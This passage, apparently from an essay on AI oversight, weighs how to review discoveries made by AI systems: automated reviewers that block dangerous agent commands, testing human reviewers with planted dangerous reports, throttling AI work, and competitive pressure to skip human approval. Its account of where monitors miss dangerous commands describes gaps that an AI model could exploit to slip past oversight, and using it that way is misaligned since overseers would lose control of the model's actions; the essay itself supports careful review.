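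AI assistants could do the first review. Mathematicians already use them to sort through new papers on arXiv. Kevin Buzzard says it has become impossible to get through each day's papers without AI tools to pick out the valuable ones (RMF24, *Upadek cennego archiwum. Naukowcy tracą kontrolę na rzecz AI?*). In Anthropic's experiment, the automatic reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the testers saw, and it didn't get worse as sessions went on.

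A human check after the automatic reviewer's would have added very little in that experiment, because the testers caught six of the 116 commands it missed, or about 5%. They did worse on these than on the rest, though six is a small number. The commands were also dangerous in familiar ways, such as destroying data. An AI reviewer that shares the laboratory AI's old belief about the filler might pass a dangerous plan for the same reason a chemist would.

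The company would need to measure how well its reviewers catch dangerous reports, and it can learn almost nothing about this from their ordinary work. Each of the 30 reviewers sees about 333 reports a year, of which one or two are dangerous, and nobody may ever learn that one got through. If the company slips 50 invented dangerous reports into the queue and the team stops 40 of them, the team's true detection rate is probably between about 69% and 91%. Those 50 reviews take 300 hours, or 0.5% of the team's year. Measuring each reviewer that precisely would take 300 hours per person, or seven and a half weeks, so the company can realistically test only the team as a whole. The invented reports will also resemble dangers that people already know about, so a good score is weaker evidence that the team would catch dangers nobody has thought of.

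The last remedy is to slow the AI down. Ten reviewers can handle 13 reports a day, so the company could stop its AI systems from starting new work whenever, say, 26 reports are waiting. This protects the quality of review better than the other remedies, because nobody has to hurry. It also has the biggest downside, since the company gives up about two-thirds of the discoveries it could have made.

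### The cost of waiting

Review delays add up when each discovery depends on the one before. Suppose a project needs 20 discoveries in a row, the AI makes one every two days, and each review takes three days. The project takes 40 days without review and 100 days with it, because the AI is idle for 60 days. If the project is a new medicine, people who could have recovered will wait two months longer for it.

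Avasthi (2026) argues that under arXiv's cap, "human bandwidth" now determines how much science enters the record each month, when the amount of science being done should. Medicine gives an idea of what is at stake. If the assistant that Cusacovich and colleagues tested works as well in real clinics as it did in their test, then without it, the doctor's list of possible diagnoses would omit the right one in about 12 more of every 100 difficult consultations.

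A careful developer may also lose its lead. Schulman expects companies run by AI to operate much faster than those run by people, which would create strong incentives to hand over decisions, possibly in armies and governments too. On a smaller scale, Anthropic reports that business customers who let software approve an agent's actions complete about 25% more changes to their code, though these customers may have been more productive anyway. If a rival that doesn't require human approval finishes the same project in 40 days, requiring it may only ensure that the less careful company finishes first.

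This argument is strongest against review that stops all of the AI's work. A company can let the AI continue with work that the discovery doesn't affect, review the reports that hold up other work first, and keep long reviews for the few discoveries that could do serious harm. In the example, if only four of the 20 discoveries need the three-day review, the project takes 52 days instead of 100. The four reviews add 12 days, a modest delay if one of them prevents a fire that would have destroyed the laboratory.

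The question is harder to answer when the harm would fall on everyone and a rival is close behind. For example, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic could have kept the disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis from the world by waiting. But each could still have checked whether its own AI was safe to run afterwards, and that check is just as useful when a rival is rushing. A developer that skips it to stay ahead gains a few days but runs an AI whose new beliefs nobody has examined. Rules that apply to all developers would remove much of the pressure to skip review. Until they exist, a company with a strict review requirement has to accept that it may sometimes come second.
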